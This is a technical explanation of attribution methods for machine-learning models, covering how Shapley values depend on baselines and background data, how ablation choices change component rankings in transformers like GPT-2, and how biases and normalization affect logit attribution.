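A simpler method removes one input at a time from the full input. With the baseline (0, 0), removing $x_1$ lowers the output by 6, and so does removing $x_2$. These effects sum to 12, twice the total change of 6, because both include the whole product. Adding one input at a time to the baseline gives effects of 0 and 0, which omit the product. With two inputs, each input's Shapley value is the average of its effects under these two methods.

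### What absence means

A trained model usually needs a value for every input, so the value function has to put something in place of the absent ones. The table above uses a single reference input $r$. Two other value functions average over data:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{single reference:} \quad & v(S) = f(x_S, r_{\bar S}) \\
\text{marginal:} \quad & v(S) = \mathbb{E}_R\big[f(x_S, R_{\bar S})\big] \\
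\text{conditional:} \quad & v(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\big]
\end{aligned}$$

Here $x_S$ holds the actual values of the present inputs, and $\bar S$ is the set of absent ones. The marginal version fills in the absent inputs with values from background examples, regardless of $x_S$, while the conditional version uses only values that occur together with $x_S$.

*The Explanation Game* (Merrick and Taly, 2019) shows the difference with a model that recommends whether a moving company should hire an applicant. The model outputs 1 for men and 0 for women, and does not use lifting ability. In the data, 50% of applicants are men who lift well, 40% are men who don't, and 10% are women who don't. The table gives explanations of the output of 1 for a man who lifts well.

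| Value function | Starting value | Being male | Lifting well |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Single reference: a woman who doesn't lift well | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Marginal | 0.9 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Conditional | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Under the conditional version, lifting gets half the credit although the model ignores it. Every good lifter in the data is male, so knowing only that an applicant lifts well raises the expected output from 0.9 to 1. An auditor who saw these shares could conclude that the model relies on sex and lifting equally. Again, the auditor could not detect the mistake from the starting value, which is 0.9 under both averaging methods.

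The marginal version gives zero to any feature that the model ignores. But it does so by running the model on combinations of features that may never occur, such as, in this example, a woman who lifts well. *RelShap* (2026) criticizes methods that fill in absent features from training data for this reason. The model's output for such a combination may be meaningless, but it still affects the shares.

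The marginal and conditional versions agree when the features are independent. For the function $x_1 + 3x_2$ at (1, 1), with standard normal features, the marginal shares are 1 and 3. If the features have a correlation of $\alpha$, the conditional shares are $1 + \alpha$ and $3 - \alpha$. At a correlation of 0.9 these are 1.9 and 2.1, which are nearly equal even though one weight is three times the other.

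Software can make this choice easy to miss. Sarpong and Commey point out that TreeSHAP, a fast method for computing Shapley values for decision trees, supports both a marginal value function and an approximation of the conditional one. These value functions give different attributions whenever the features are correlated.

### Interactions as a second leftover

The starting value takes care of the 5 in $x_1 x_2 + 5$, but the product also lacks a single owner. The interaction between two inputs is the part of the change that their separate effects do not explain:

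$$I_{12} = v(\{1,2\}) - v(\{1\}) - v(\{2\}) + v(\emptyset).$$

For the three baselines, the output of 11 splits as follows.

| Baseline | Starting value | $x_1$ alone | $x_2$ alone | Interaction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (0, 0) | 5 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| (1, 0) | 5 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| (2, 0) | 5 | 0 | 6 | 0 |

For two inputs, Shapley values give each input its own effect plus half of the interaction. With more components, they divide each interaction equally among the components involved. Both the shares and the size of an interaction depend on the baseline. With a baseline of (2, 0), the interaction disappears because $x_1$ already has its actual value and only $x_2$ changes.

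Deng and colleagues describe the same problem with a Taylor expansion, which approximates the network with a polynomial. A term that contains only one input belongs to that input. A term that contains several should be divided among only those inputs, but this rule doesn't determine how much each receives. Equal division is reasonable for a product, since neither factor produces anything without the other. But a share of 3 can then mean either that the input added 3 by itself or that it received half of a joint contribution of 6.

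The functional ANOVA, a decomposition from statistics, keeps the interactions separate:

$$f(x) = f_0 + \sum_i f_i(x_i) + \sum_{i<j} f_{ij}(x_i, x_j) + \dots$$

Here $f_0$ is the average output, $f_i$ is the change in that average when one fixes $x_i$, and $f_{ij}$ is the extra change from fixing both inputs, beyond their separate effects. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ are independent with averages of 1 and 0, the terms for the example are 5, 0, 3 and 3, the same as for the baseline (1, 0).

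A complete list needs a term for every set of inputs, which is more than a million terms for 20 inputs. Interaction indices shorten the list by limiting the size of the sets. With a maximum size of two, the Shapley–Taylor index gives 20 terms for single inputs and 190 for pairs. Larger interactions still have to be counted, so this index divides them among the pairs. For $x_1 x_2 x_3$ at (1, 1, 1) with a baseline of zeros, each of the three pairs gets 1/3, although the output stays at zero for any pair without the third input.

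### Measuring what the shares omit

Kumar, Scheidegger and colleagues (2021), in *Shapley Residuals*, measure the information lost when Shapley values divide interactions equally among components. They do this by measuring how far each component is from having no interactions, in which case it would change the output by the same amount whichever components were already present.

Let $\nabla v$ list the change in $v$ at every step that adds one component to a set. Let $\nabla_i v$ be the same list with zeros at every step that adds a component other than $i$. Kumar and colleagues find the value function $v_i$ whose own list of changes, $\nabla v_i$, is closest to $\nabla_i v$ by least squares. Its value with all components present is the Shapley value of $i$, and the Shapley residual is the mismatch that remains:

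$$r_i = \nabla_i v - \nabla v_i.$$

The residual is zero exactly when input $i$ has no interactions. With two inputs, its length is half the size of the interaction. For the product, the length is 3 with a starting value of (0, 0), 1.5 with (1, 0) and 0 with (2, 0).

Two models can have identical Shapley values and different residuals. If the features are independent and average zero, $x_1 + x_2 + x_3$ and $x_1 + 2x_2 x_3$ both output 3 at (1, 1, 1), and every feature has a Shapley value of 1 in both models. In the second model, raising $x_2$ by 1 raises the output by 2, while raising $x_1$ by 1 raises it by 1. The residuals of $x_2$ and $x_3$ are nonzero in that model, which indicates that their Shapley values do not predict the effect of changing them.

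Interactions can also reduce an important feature's share to zero. Kumar and colleagues give the example of an admissions rule, $g + d - 2dg$, where $g$ is −1 for men and 1 for women, and $d$ is 1 or −1 for two departments. The rule admits applicants with a positive score. A woman who applies to department 1 scores 0 and is rejected, while a man who applies there scores 2 and is admitted, so gender decides the outcome. If both features average zero and are independent, the starting value is 0 and the woman's Shapley values for gender and department are both 0, which correctly sum to her score. The values are 0 because each feature raises the expected score by 1 when it comes first and lowers it by 1 when it comes second.

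The same kind of cancellation occurred in a decision tree that Kumar and colleagues trained to predict whether an office was occupied. For one example, knowing only the light level raised the predicted probability from 0.24 to 0.40. Once the hour was known, adding the light level lowered the probability from 0.25 to 0.01. Light's share is the average of these two changes, +0.16 and −0.24, which is −0.04. Light therefore looks unimportant, although it changed the prediction considerably in both cases.

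Exact residuals are practical only up to about 20 to 30 features, because each residual has an entry for every step between feature sets. Kumar and colleagues also caution that they have not tested whether residuals help people make better decisions about a model.

### The background dataset and the question it answers

Merrick and Taly prove that, with a marginal value function, each Shapley value is the average of the single-reference Shapley values over the background examples. Choosing a background dataset therefore means choosing many baselines. As with a single baseline, the choice changes the shares even in a linear model. *TrustyAI Explainability Toolkit* (2021) points out that, in its linear example, a background of zeros gives each feature's exact contribution, but choosing that background requires knowing how the model works.

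Merrick and Taly propose treating the background as part of the question. They compared a loan applicant, whom a model had rejected with a default-risk score of 0.28, first with all applicants and then with only the accepted ones.

| Comparison group | Starting value | Recently opened accounts | Address | Debt-to-income ratio | Credit score | Income |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All applicants | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
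| Accepted applicants | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

Recently opened accounts rank first in both rows, but debt, credit score and income seem irrelevant only in the first. An applicant who wants to know why others got a loan needs the second row, since other rejected applicants are a poor comparison for that question.

The question is vaguer with the usual SHAP constant, the model's expected output. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) states it as "Why f(x) rather than E(f(x))?" and points out that perhaps no possible input has the expected output. In the hiring example, the constant is 0.9 but the model only outputs 0 or 1, so the shares explain the difference between the man's output and one that no applicant could get.

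An unsuitable background can give the largest share to an almost irrelevant feature. Merrick and Taly used a model that predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, and explained its low prediction for one person. With real people as the background, marital status had the largest share, −0.10, and capital gains had −0.03. With values drawn uniformly from each feature's range, capital gains had −0.79 and marital status had −0.03. The person had no capital gains, like over 90% of the people in the data, but nearly every uniformly drawn example had some.

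Averages over a sensible background can mislead too. In a model of hourly bicycle rentals, the hour of the day had an average share of only 3 in a prediction of 210 rentals. But against more than 60% of the individual references, it had the largest share of any feature in absolute value. Its positive and negative shares canceled in the average, so Merrick and Taly recommend checking how the shares vary across references before averaging them.

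The ranking of features can change with the choice of background examples, even when they come from the same dataset. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, kept the trained model and the input fixed and ran KernelSHAP five times, each time with 100 background examples. For a neural network trained on a large credit dataset, the top feature differed in 42.9% of the pairs of runs. Selecting the examples more carefully, with a method called CTE, reduced this to 32.0%. On two smaller datasets, the top feature stayed the same in about 96–97% of runs.

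The shares themselves changed only slightly. Features with nearly equal shares can swap places after a slight change, which probably explains much of the disagreement. Hwang and colleagues caution that they did not control all of the program's other random sampling, so the background may not explain all of the disagreement.

Using cluster centers as the background made repeated runs agree much more closely. But on the credit dataset, the resulting shares were roughly three to eight times as far from the full-training-data shares as those computed with random samples. The clusters define a different value function, so the runs agree on Shapley values for that function, not for the one defined by the full training data.

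Larger backgrounds reduce sampling noise. *An empirical study of the effect of background data size* (2022) found that they made SHAP rankings more stable, and recommends using as many examples as is practical. The features at the top and bottom of the rankings were more stable than those in the middle. *RelShap* reports that switching between the training data and the full dataset makes a negligible difference when their distributions match. Neither result helps someone choose a population to compare with, because more examples only give a more precise answer for the population already chosen.

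### Replacement values for heads and neurons

The components in Shapley values can also be internal parts of a network. *Circuit Fingerprints* (2026) uses the queries, keys and values of an attention head, the three kinds of vectors from which the head computes its output. To make a component absent, its activations from the original prompt are replaced with those from a corrupted prompt, which lacks information that the task requires. The three shares sum to the head's score with all three components original minus its score with all three corrupted. Three components require only eight combinations, but treating each of the 144 heads of GPT-2 small as a component would require about $2 \times 10^{43}$, too many to compute exact Shapley values.

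Most researchers instead remove one component at a time and measure the damage, which they call ablation. The effects need not sum to the total, for the same reason that removing each factor of the product gave 6 and 6. Ablation also needs a replacement value, and the common ones correspond to different baselines:

- Zero ablation sets the component's output to zero.
- Mean ablation uses its average output over a set of inputs.
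- Resample ablation uses its output on another, randomly chosen input.
- Counterfactual ablation uses its output on a matched input that lacks the relevant information.
- Optimal ablation uses the constant that harms the model least on average.

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) notes that there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral state for a component. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) splits a head's output into its average and its deviation from that average on the current input. Zero ablation removes both, while mean ablation removes only the deviation.

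The choice between zero and mean ablation determines whether a component's average contribution is counted in its own effect or in the starting value. Suppose one head adds 4.1 to a logit on a given prompt and 4.0 on average, while another adds 1.0 on that prompt and 0 on average. If nothing else changes, zero ablation gives effects of 4.1 and 1.0, so the first head ranks higher. Mean ablation moves the first head's average of 4.0 into the starting value, which leaves effects of 0.1 and 1.0, so the second head ranks higher.

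Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, measured how much the choice matters for the attention heads and feed-forward blocks of GPT-2 small on the task of completing sentences with the right person's name. They ranked the components with each method and calculated each ranking's correlation with the one from counterfactual ablation, which replaced the names in the prompt with random ones. A rank correlation of 1 means identical rankings.

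| Replacement | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation | Damage from optimal ablation as a share of the damage from this method |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Zero | 0.590 | 11.1% |
| Resampled | 0.828 | 17.7% |
| Mean | 0.825 | 33.0% |
| Optimal | 0.907 | 100% |

The last column is for the median component. Li and Janson point out that replacing a value deletes the information it carried, but can also insert false information, which they call spoofing. All four replacements in the table delete all the information the component carried about the current input. Since the optimal constant does only a ninth as much damage as zero, they attribute the rest of zero's damage to spoofing.

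The correlations show that the ranking depends on the replacement, but not which ranking is right. Counterfactual ablation is also a choice of baseline, and Li and Janson acknowledge that its replacement values can still carry useful information about the original prompt.

The replacement also affects how many components a task seems to need. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) kept a subset of a model's components and ablated the rest. Zero ablation required a larger subset than mean ablation to maintain good performance. The paper's explanation is that zeroing even an irrelevant component can give later components inputs unlike any from training. A count of important components therefore depends on the replacement used. For example, Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, found that eight components were enough to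 reproduce a typical prediction in a small language model when everything else at that position was set to zero.

The choice between zero and mean ablation sometimes makes little difference. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) ablated the five heads of Llama-3.1-8B that mattered most for GSM8K, a set of math word problems. Performance fell by 40.6% with zero ablation and 36.3% with mean ablation, a difference well within the variation between runs. The study used zero ablation everywhere else, so the comparison shows that these five heads matter under both replacements but doesn't test whether mean ablation would have picked the same ones.

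Rankings can also depend on where a replacement value of zero is applied. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, compared two ways to ablate the heads of GPT-2 small on a task that required copying a word from earlier in the text. An attention layer places the outputs of its 12 heads side by side, then mixes them by multiplying by a matrix. Setting one head's slice to zero before the mixing removes that head, while setting a slice of the same size to zero afterwards removes part of every head's output.

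Huang found the second version in existing code. Across the 144 heads, the effects from the two versions had a correlation of only 0.057, and their lists of the five most important heads did not overlap. The second version computes a valid difference between two outputs, but the component it leaves out is not the head named in the results.

With the correct version, removing one of the top five heads lowered the log-probability of the right word by 0.412 on average, compared with 0.029 for randomly chosen heads. Four of the five were in the first two layers. The evidence that they were specific to copying was weak. In a larger repetition, the difference between their effects on copying and on arithmetic was not clearly larger than it was for random heads. Part of their effect may come from outputs that are nearly the same on every prompt, like those of the first-layer components that Chen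 and colleagues compared to a bias. Mean ablation would leave such outputs in place, but Huang did not run it.

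## Biases in the logit attribution of transformers

Ablation requires a new run of the model for every component. Logit attribution needs only one run, because a transformer's final residual stream is already a sum. In GPT-2, the stream at the last position is

$$x = e + p + \sum_{l,h} a_{l,h} + \sum_l m_l + \sum_l \big(b_O^l + b_{\text{out}}^l\big).$$

Here $e$ is the token's embedding, $p$ is the position vector, $a_{l,h}$ is the output of head $h$ in layer $l$, and $m_l$ is the output of that layer's feed-forward block (MLP) without its output bias. The last sum contains the output biases of the attention layers and the MLPs.

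GPT-2 then applies LayerNorm, which subtracts the average of the stream's entries, divides by the normalization scale $s$, multiplies by a learned vector $\gamma$ and adds a learned bias $b_{\text{LN}}$. The logit of token $t$ is the dot product of the result with $u_t$, the token's output direction. With $s$ frozen at its value in the actual run, each term $c$ of the sum contributes

$$\Big(\gamma \odot \frac{c - \bar c}{s}\Big) \cdot u_t,$$

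where $\bar c$ is the average of the entries of $c$. These contributions plus $b_{\text{LN}} \cdot u_t$ equal the logit exactly, although freezing the scale ignores each component's effect on $s$. To explain why token A leads token B, one uses $u_A - u_B$ in place of $u_t$.

### Which constants get a row

Several biases add a constant vector or number to this calculation:

- The value bias, $b_V$, is part of a head's output. The head adds it to the value vector of every token it reads.
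- The attention output bias, $b_O$, belongs to a whole attention layer.
- The MLP output bias, $b_{\text{out}}$, belongs to a feed-forward block.
- The final LayerNorm bias, $b_{\text{LN}}$, comes after the division by $s$.
- The unembedding bias, $b_U$, adds one number to each token's logit. GPT-2 doesn't have one, but some models do.

Some biases contribute different amounts to a logit on different prompts, even though the bias vectors are constant. LayerNorm divides the value, attention output and MLP output biases by $s$, so a bias that contributes −3 when $s$ is 10 contributes −2 when $s$ is 15. The final LayerNorm bias and the unembedding bias are not divided by $s$, so they contribute the same amount to a given token's logit on every prompt.

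Other biases affect the logit without adding a term to the sum. GPT-2's query biases help determine which tokens a head attends to. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) traces the model's heavy attention to the first token partly to a learned query bias, and disrupting any part of this mechanism weakens, removes or relocates the effect. A query bias can therefore change a head's contribution considerably. A key bias in GPT-2 has no effect, because it changes a query's score for every token by the same amount and softmax cancels the change. In experiments on several language tasks, *Role of Bias Terms in Dot Product Attention* finds that the value bias matters more than the query bias.

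The constants a user sees depend on the software. TransformerLens, a popular library for this kind of analysis, has several functions that split the residual stream into rows, and these functions put the biases in different places (*Coverage for transformer_lens/ActivationCache.py*, 2026).

| Function | Rows | Attention output bias | MLP output bias |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| `decompose_resid` | Embeddings, attention layers, MLPs | In the attention layer's row | In the MLP's row |
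| `get_full_resid_decomposition`, with neurons | Embeddings, heads, neurons, "bias" | In "bias" | In "bias" |
| `get_full_resid_decomposition`, without neurons | Embeddings, heads, MLPs, "bias" | In "bias" | In the MLP's row |
| `stack_head_results` | Heads and an optional "remainder" | In "remainder" | In "remainder" |

The "bias" row adds up the biases of all layers, so it can't show which layer a constant came from. Its content also depends on whether the user asked for individual neurons.

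None of these functions has a row for the final LayerNorm bias. By default, the library moves this bias into the unembedding bias when it loads a model. `logit_attrs` then takes the dot product of each row with the token's output direction but doesn't add the unembedding bias, so the contributions sum to the logit minus that bias. This applies even to GPT-2, which has an unembedding bias only because the library created one.

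Published formulas often leave out constants. *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues, 2023) includes the attention output bias in its description of a layer, but drops the biases from its logit equation "to save space". *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic* (2026), which studies models that distinguish elliptic curves of different rank, equates the logit difference with a sum over heads and MLPs, with no term for embeddings or biases.

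If the LayerNorm scale is frozen at its actual value and every term is included, the contributions sum exactly to the logit. *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* (2026) lists the embeddings and the outputs of the attention and feed-forward layers, and describes their sum as approximate because the scale is frozen. If the sum differs from the logit by more than rounding error, the likely cause is a missing constant, such as the final LayerNorm bias.

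### Rewriting the model without changing it

Moving a bias from one part of a model to another can change the attribution even if every output stays the same. The value bias is the simplest case. Suppose a head gives token $j$ the attention weight $A_j$ and reads the value vector $v_j + b_V$ from it. The head's output is

$$\sum_j A_j (v_j + b_V) W_O = \sum_j A_j v_j W_O + b_V W_O,$$

because the attention weights sum to 1. The head adds $b_V W_O$ to the stream whatever it reads. One can therefore set the value bias to zero and add $b_V W_O$ to the layer's output bias instead, which researchers call folding. The documentation page TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.HookedTransformer* shows that the library does this by default, and gives the reason that it makes no difference to the model which head the bias belongs to.

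For example, suppose token A's logit exceeds token B's by 1.5, with a head contributing +4, an MLP +0.5 and the biases −3. If 2 of the head's 4 comes from its value bias, folding that part into the bias term leaves the head with +2 and the biases with −1. Conversely, if the remaining −1 comes from the layer's output bias, and the head's output matrix can produce that bias vector, one can move it into the head's value bias.

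| Version of the same model | Head | MLP | Biases | Lead of A |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Value bias in the head | +4 | +0.5 | −3 | 1.5 |
| Value bias folded into the layer | +2 | +0.5 | −1 | 1.5 |
| Both biases in the head | +1 | +0.5 | 0 | 1.5 |

The head's contribution is eight, four or two times the MLP's, depending on the version. All three lists have the correct sum.

Zero ablation has the same problem. If nothing else changes, setting the head's output to zero lowers A's lead by 4 in the first version and by 2 in the second. Two researchers who load GPT-2 with different settings can therefore get different results for the same head. Mean ablation gives the same result in both versions, because the average output includes the value bias whenever the actual output does.

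Folding also affects attributions to tokens. Ferrando and colleagues split a head's output among the tokens it attends to, dividing the value bias in proportion to attention. If the head in the example gives one token a weight of 0.75 and another 0.25, the first receives 1.5 of the bias's contribution of 2 and the second receives 0.5. After folding, neither token receives any of the bias's contribution.

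LayerNorm's scale $\gamma$ and bias $b_{\text{LN}}$ can also be folded into a linear layer that follows it. If that layer has weights $W$ and bias $b$, folding replaces $b$ with $b + b_{\text{LN}} W$ and multiplies $\gamma$ into $W$. In an attention layer, this moves the LayerNorm bias into the query, key and value biases. According to TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.weight_processing module*, the library creates these biases if the model has none, as in GPT-Neo. Folding the value biases then moves part of the LayerNorm bias into the attention layer's output bias. A nonzero "bias" row therefore doesn't show that the original attention layer had a bias of that size.

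Some rewritings don't change any component's contribution. For example, the library can subtract the average from every set of weights that writes to the residual stream, but LayerNorm subtracts the average anyway.

### The final bias and word frequency

The constant that `logit_attrs` leaves out has a clear function in GPT-2. In *Transformer Language Models Handle Word Frequency in Prediction Head*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2023) removed the final LayerNorm bias and ran the models on 5,000 sequences of web text. They averaged the predicted probabilities over all positions and used KL divergence (zero for identical distributions) to measure how far this average was from the word frequencies in the training corpus. They also measured the change in perplexity.

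| Model | Divergence with bias | Without bias | Perplexity with bias | Without bias |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 small | 0.14 | 0.83 | 19.4 | 65.9 |
| GPT-2 medium | 0.14 | 0.34 | 14.6 | 21.3 |
| GPT-2 large | 0.14 | 0.17 | 12.7 | 13.6 |
| GPT-2 XL | 0.14 | 0.17 | 11.4 | 12.1 |

Without the bias, the models gave too little probability to common words and too much to rare ones. In GPT-2 small, the amount the bias adds to a word's logit, which is the dot product of the bias with the word's output direction, had a rank correlation of 0.78 with the word's frequency.

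The bias also adapts to new training text. After Kobayashi and colleagues trained GPT-2 small further on abstracts of machine learning papers, the bias's correlation with word frequencies in the abstracts rose from 0.38 to 0.62, and its correlation with the original frequencies fell from 0.78 to 0.73.

An attribution that omits the final bias can't fully account for a common word's lead over a rare one, because part of that lead comes from the bias. The omission matters less if the two words are about equally frequent, as two first names might be, because the bias then adds similar amounts to both.

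The effect is much weaker in the larger models, although their predictions match the corpus frequencies just as well, so they must also represent word frequency somewhere else. The location is hard to guess from the architecture. In BERT base, removing the final LayerNorm bias raised the divergence from 0.20 to 0.39. Removing the unembedding bias raised it only to 0.23, even though that bias has one entry per word and seems the natural place for word frequencies.

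*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025), a study of a chess-playing transformer, groups the biases of the model's attention, feed-forward and normalization layers into a single term. It suggests that these biases may encode prior knowledge about chess or correct for differences in how successive layers represent the same information. It considers both likely and describes separating the two effects as an open problem.

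### Word frequency in models without a final bias

Many recent models without biases in their linear layers also use RMSNorm, which has no bias and doesn't subtract the average. If a model has no biases at all, the "bias" row is zero and the other contributions add up to the logit, again with the scale frozen. But word frequency still influences the predictions, and must do so through the components.

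In *The Direction of Ignorance*, Liu, Arora and colleagues (2026) found how Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Pythia models represent token frequencies. They looked for a vector $d$ whose dot product with each token's output direction gives the logarithm of the token's frequency, up to a constant. They found it with a least-squares fit on the most frequent 70% of tokens in the vocabulary, without running the model. The vector reproduced the frequency distribution well in trained models, but in untrained models it did little better than assuming that all tokens are equally common.

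Liu and colleagues then split the normalized final state $y$ into a multiple of $d$ and a perpendicular remainder:

$$y = \lambda d + y_{\text{context}}.$$

The multiple $\lambda$ measures how strongly the prediction uses word frequencies. A value of 1 applies them in full, 0 removes them, and a negative value favors rare tokens.

In GPT-2, the final bias adds the same amount to a word's logit at every position, but here the amount varies with the context. Averaged over 200 Wikipedia passages, $\lambda$ was high at the start and fell as the model processed more text. It stayed high when the tokens were shuffled, and it jumped when the text switched to another article partway through. In Llama-3.1-70B it eventually became negative.

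In these models, the influence of word frequency is part of the ordinary contributions rather than a leftover term. With the scale frozen, one could also calculate how much each head or MLP adds to $\lambda$. This would distinguish heads that favor a token because of the context from heads that favor common tokens in general. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) had already found individual neurons that move the output toward or away from token frequencies, and Liu and colleagues explain such neurons by how much they write in the direction of $d$.

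The split into $\lambda d$ and $y_{\text{context}}$ is exact, but it doesn't fully separate frequency from context. Although the two vectors are perpendicular in the residual stream, their logits can be correlated, so $y_{\text{context}}$ can also favor common tokens.

### Components that act like biases

Like massive activations, a head that mostly attends to the first token can act like a bias without any bias parameters. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) found that completely preventing this attention made the model worse, but moderately reducing it improved performance.

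The folding argument applies here too, provided every text starts with the same marker. Since the attention weights sum to 1, one can subtract the marker's value vector from all the values that a head reads and add it back once as a constant. Suppose a head gives the marker a weight of 0.8 and another token 0.2, and that with full attention they would contribute −1 and +5. The usual attribution gives the marker −0.8 and the other token +1, for a total of 0.2. After the rewriting, the marker gets 0, the other token gets 0.2 × (5 + 1) = 1.2, and the layer has a new bias of −1, so the total is still 0.2. A zero in the "bias" row of a model without biases therefore also depends partly on how one writes the model down.

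MLPs also contribute constants. *Transformer MLP Gate Thresholds Are Couplings to a Carried Reference Direction* (Tuomi, 2026) measured the average residual stream over many texts in the 2.7-billion-parameter model Phi-2. Between layers 2 and 28, the average vector was 33–44% as long as a typical stream vector. Nearly every attention layer and MLP added a small amount in a similar direction. The bias parameters supplied 41–47% of this constant, so the "bias" row would omit more than half of it.

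Most MLP units in Phi-2 are inactive at any given position, and Tuomi found that this average vector keeps them that way, much as a negative bias would. Removing it at layer 10 made about nine times as many units strongly active. The same mechanism exists in Qwen2.5-1.5B, whose MLP units have no bias parameter. Logit attribution doesn't measure this effect, because it counts only what a component adds to the final stream and not how that addition changes later layers.

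### Raw contributions and deviations from the mean

Like mean ablation, logit attribution can measure each component relative to its average output over a dataset. It subtracts each component's average and reports the sum of the averages as one constant. In the earlier example, suppose the average outputs of the head and the MLP, projected onto the direction for A over B, are +1.7 and +1.5 after folding.

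| | Head | MLP | Constant | Lead of A |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Raw contributions | +2 | +0.5 | −1 | 1.5 |
| Deviations from the mean | +0.3 | −1 | +2.2 | 1.5 |

The MLP favors A in the first row, but by less than it usually does, so its deviation is negative.

The deviations have the advantage that folding can't change them. Before folding, the head contributes 4 and its average is 3.7, so the deviation is again 0.3. This is exact only if one averages the output vectors and then divides by the current prompt's scale. Averaging the finished contributions instead mixes the scales of different prompts, so a bias wouldn't fully cancel.

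Raw contributions can overstate how much a component helps distinguish inputs. *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic* reports that the second layer's MLP had a mean absolute contribution 7.5 times that of an individual head. An MLP that added the same large number for every curve would also score highly on this measure. The paper's other statistic, that all the heads together account for less than 15% of the variance in the logits, is better evidence because a constant contribution adds no variance.

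A component whose output is nearly constant can still be necessary. *Interpreting Affine Recurrence Learning in GPT-style Transformers* (2024) studied a small transformer that predicts the next term of a number sequence. Replacing first-layer outputs with their averages raised the mean squared error only from 0.0001 to 0.0002, and the paper suggests that one head in that layer effectively acts as a bias. Its deviations from its average output would be close to zero, but deleting the head could still raise the error, since later layers may rely on the constant.

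The main disadvantage of deviations is that they depend on the dataset. Tuomi compared the average direction inside Phi-2 for different kinds of text, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions. The similarity was 0.97–0.98 between two samples of prose, but 0.76–0.84 between prose and code. Averages from prose would therefore leave part of the constant in an attribution for code. The average can also differ by position, which is why *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* calculates a separate average for each position when it ablates components.

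A narrow dataset can hide the mechanism a researcher is looking for. If every prompt has the same correct answer, a head that always supplies this answer has a large average output and almost no deviation from it. If the answers vary, as with different names, the average contains little of any particular name, so the head's contribution appears in the deviation. *Thinking Sparks!* had a related problem comparing groups of attention heads. Its preliminary tests with mean ablation often distinguished only weakly between the groups, so it used zero ablation, which it presents as a test of the model's sensitivity to losing a head.

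## The normalization scale that every component affects

The contributions in logit attribution add up to the logit only because the method freezes the normalization scale. The model computes this scale from the whole residual stream, so each component affects the scale and, through it, the contributions of all the others.

The two common kinds of normalization are

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{LayerNorm}(x) &= \gamma \odot \frac{x - \mathrm{mean}(x)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(x) + \epsilon}} + \beta, \\
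\text{RMSNorm}(x) &= \gamma \odot \frac{x}{\sqrt{\mathrm{mean}(x^2) + \epsilon}},
\end{aligned}$$

where $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are learned vectors and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the Llama, Mistral and Qwen models use RMSNorm.

Subtracting the average and multiplying by $\gamma$ are linear operations, so one can apply them to each component separately and add the results. The LayerNorm bias $\beta$ is a constant. Only the division is a problem, because the divisor depends on all the components together. (Batch normalization doesn't have this problem, since its divisor stays the same for every input after training.)

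### Two components and one divisor

Suppose the stream is the sum of two components, $a = (3, 0)$ and $b = (0, 4)$, and the model divides the stream by its length, as RMSNorm does apart from a constant factor. The stream is (3, 4), its length is 5, and the normalized stream is (0.6, 0.8). If a token's output direction is (1, 0), its logit is 0.6.

Component $b$ adds nothing in the output direction, but it increases the stream's length from 3 to 5, which lowers the logit from 1 to 0.6. Four methods treat this effect differently.

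| Method | $a$ | $b$ | Sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Frozen scale | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Direct effect | 0.6 | −0.4 | 0.2 |
| Gradient times input | 0.384 | −0.384 | 0 |
| Shapley values | 0.8 | −0.2 | 0.6 |

- With a frozen scale, one divides each component by 5 and projects it onto the output direction. This gives 3/5 for $a$ and 0 for $b$.
- For the direct effect, one removes a component just before the normalization and computes the scale again. Without $a$, the logit is 0, so the effect of $a$ is 0.6. Without $b$, the logit is 1, so the effect of $b$ is 0.6 − 1 = −0.4.
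- For gradient times input, the derivatives of the logit with respect to the two entries of the stream are $4^2/5^3 = 0.128$ and $-(3 \times 4)/5^3 = -0.096$. Multiplying them by 3 and 4 gives 0.384 and −0.384.
- For Shapley values, suppose an empty stream gives a logit of 0. Then $a$ adds 1 if it comes first and 0.6 if it comes second, while $b$ adds 0 or −0.4. The averages are 0.8 and −0.2.

The frozen scale and Shapley values both give the correct total of 0.6, but only Shapley values give $b$ a nonzero attribution. The direct effects sum to 0.4 less than the total because $b$ lowers the logit only when $a$ is present, which is an interaction.

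Freezing the scale can also give credit to a component whose removal would not change the logit. If two components each add (1.5, 2), the stream is again (3, 4), and each gets a frozen-scale contribution of 0.3. Removing either one halves the stream without changing its direction, so the logit stays at 0.6 and both direct effects are zero. The token in *READ* that only stretches or shrinks the stream is another such case.

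### Why gradient times input sums to zero

The two contributions from gradient times input cancel for any stream, because rescaling the stream doesn't change the normalized result. For any positive number $k$,

$$f(kx) = f(x).$$

Differentiating both sides with respect to $k$ at $k = 1$ gives

$$\sum_i x_i\,\partial_i f(x) = 0.$$

The stream is the sum of its components, so their contributions also sum to zero. The same argument gave the correct total for ReLU networks without biases because their outputs grow in proportion to the input, whereas a normalized output doesn't grow with its input.

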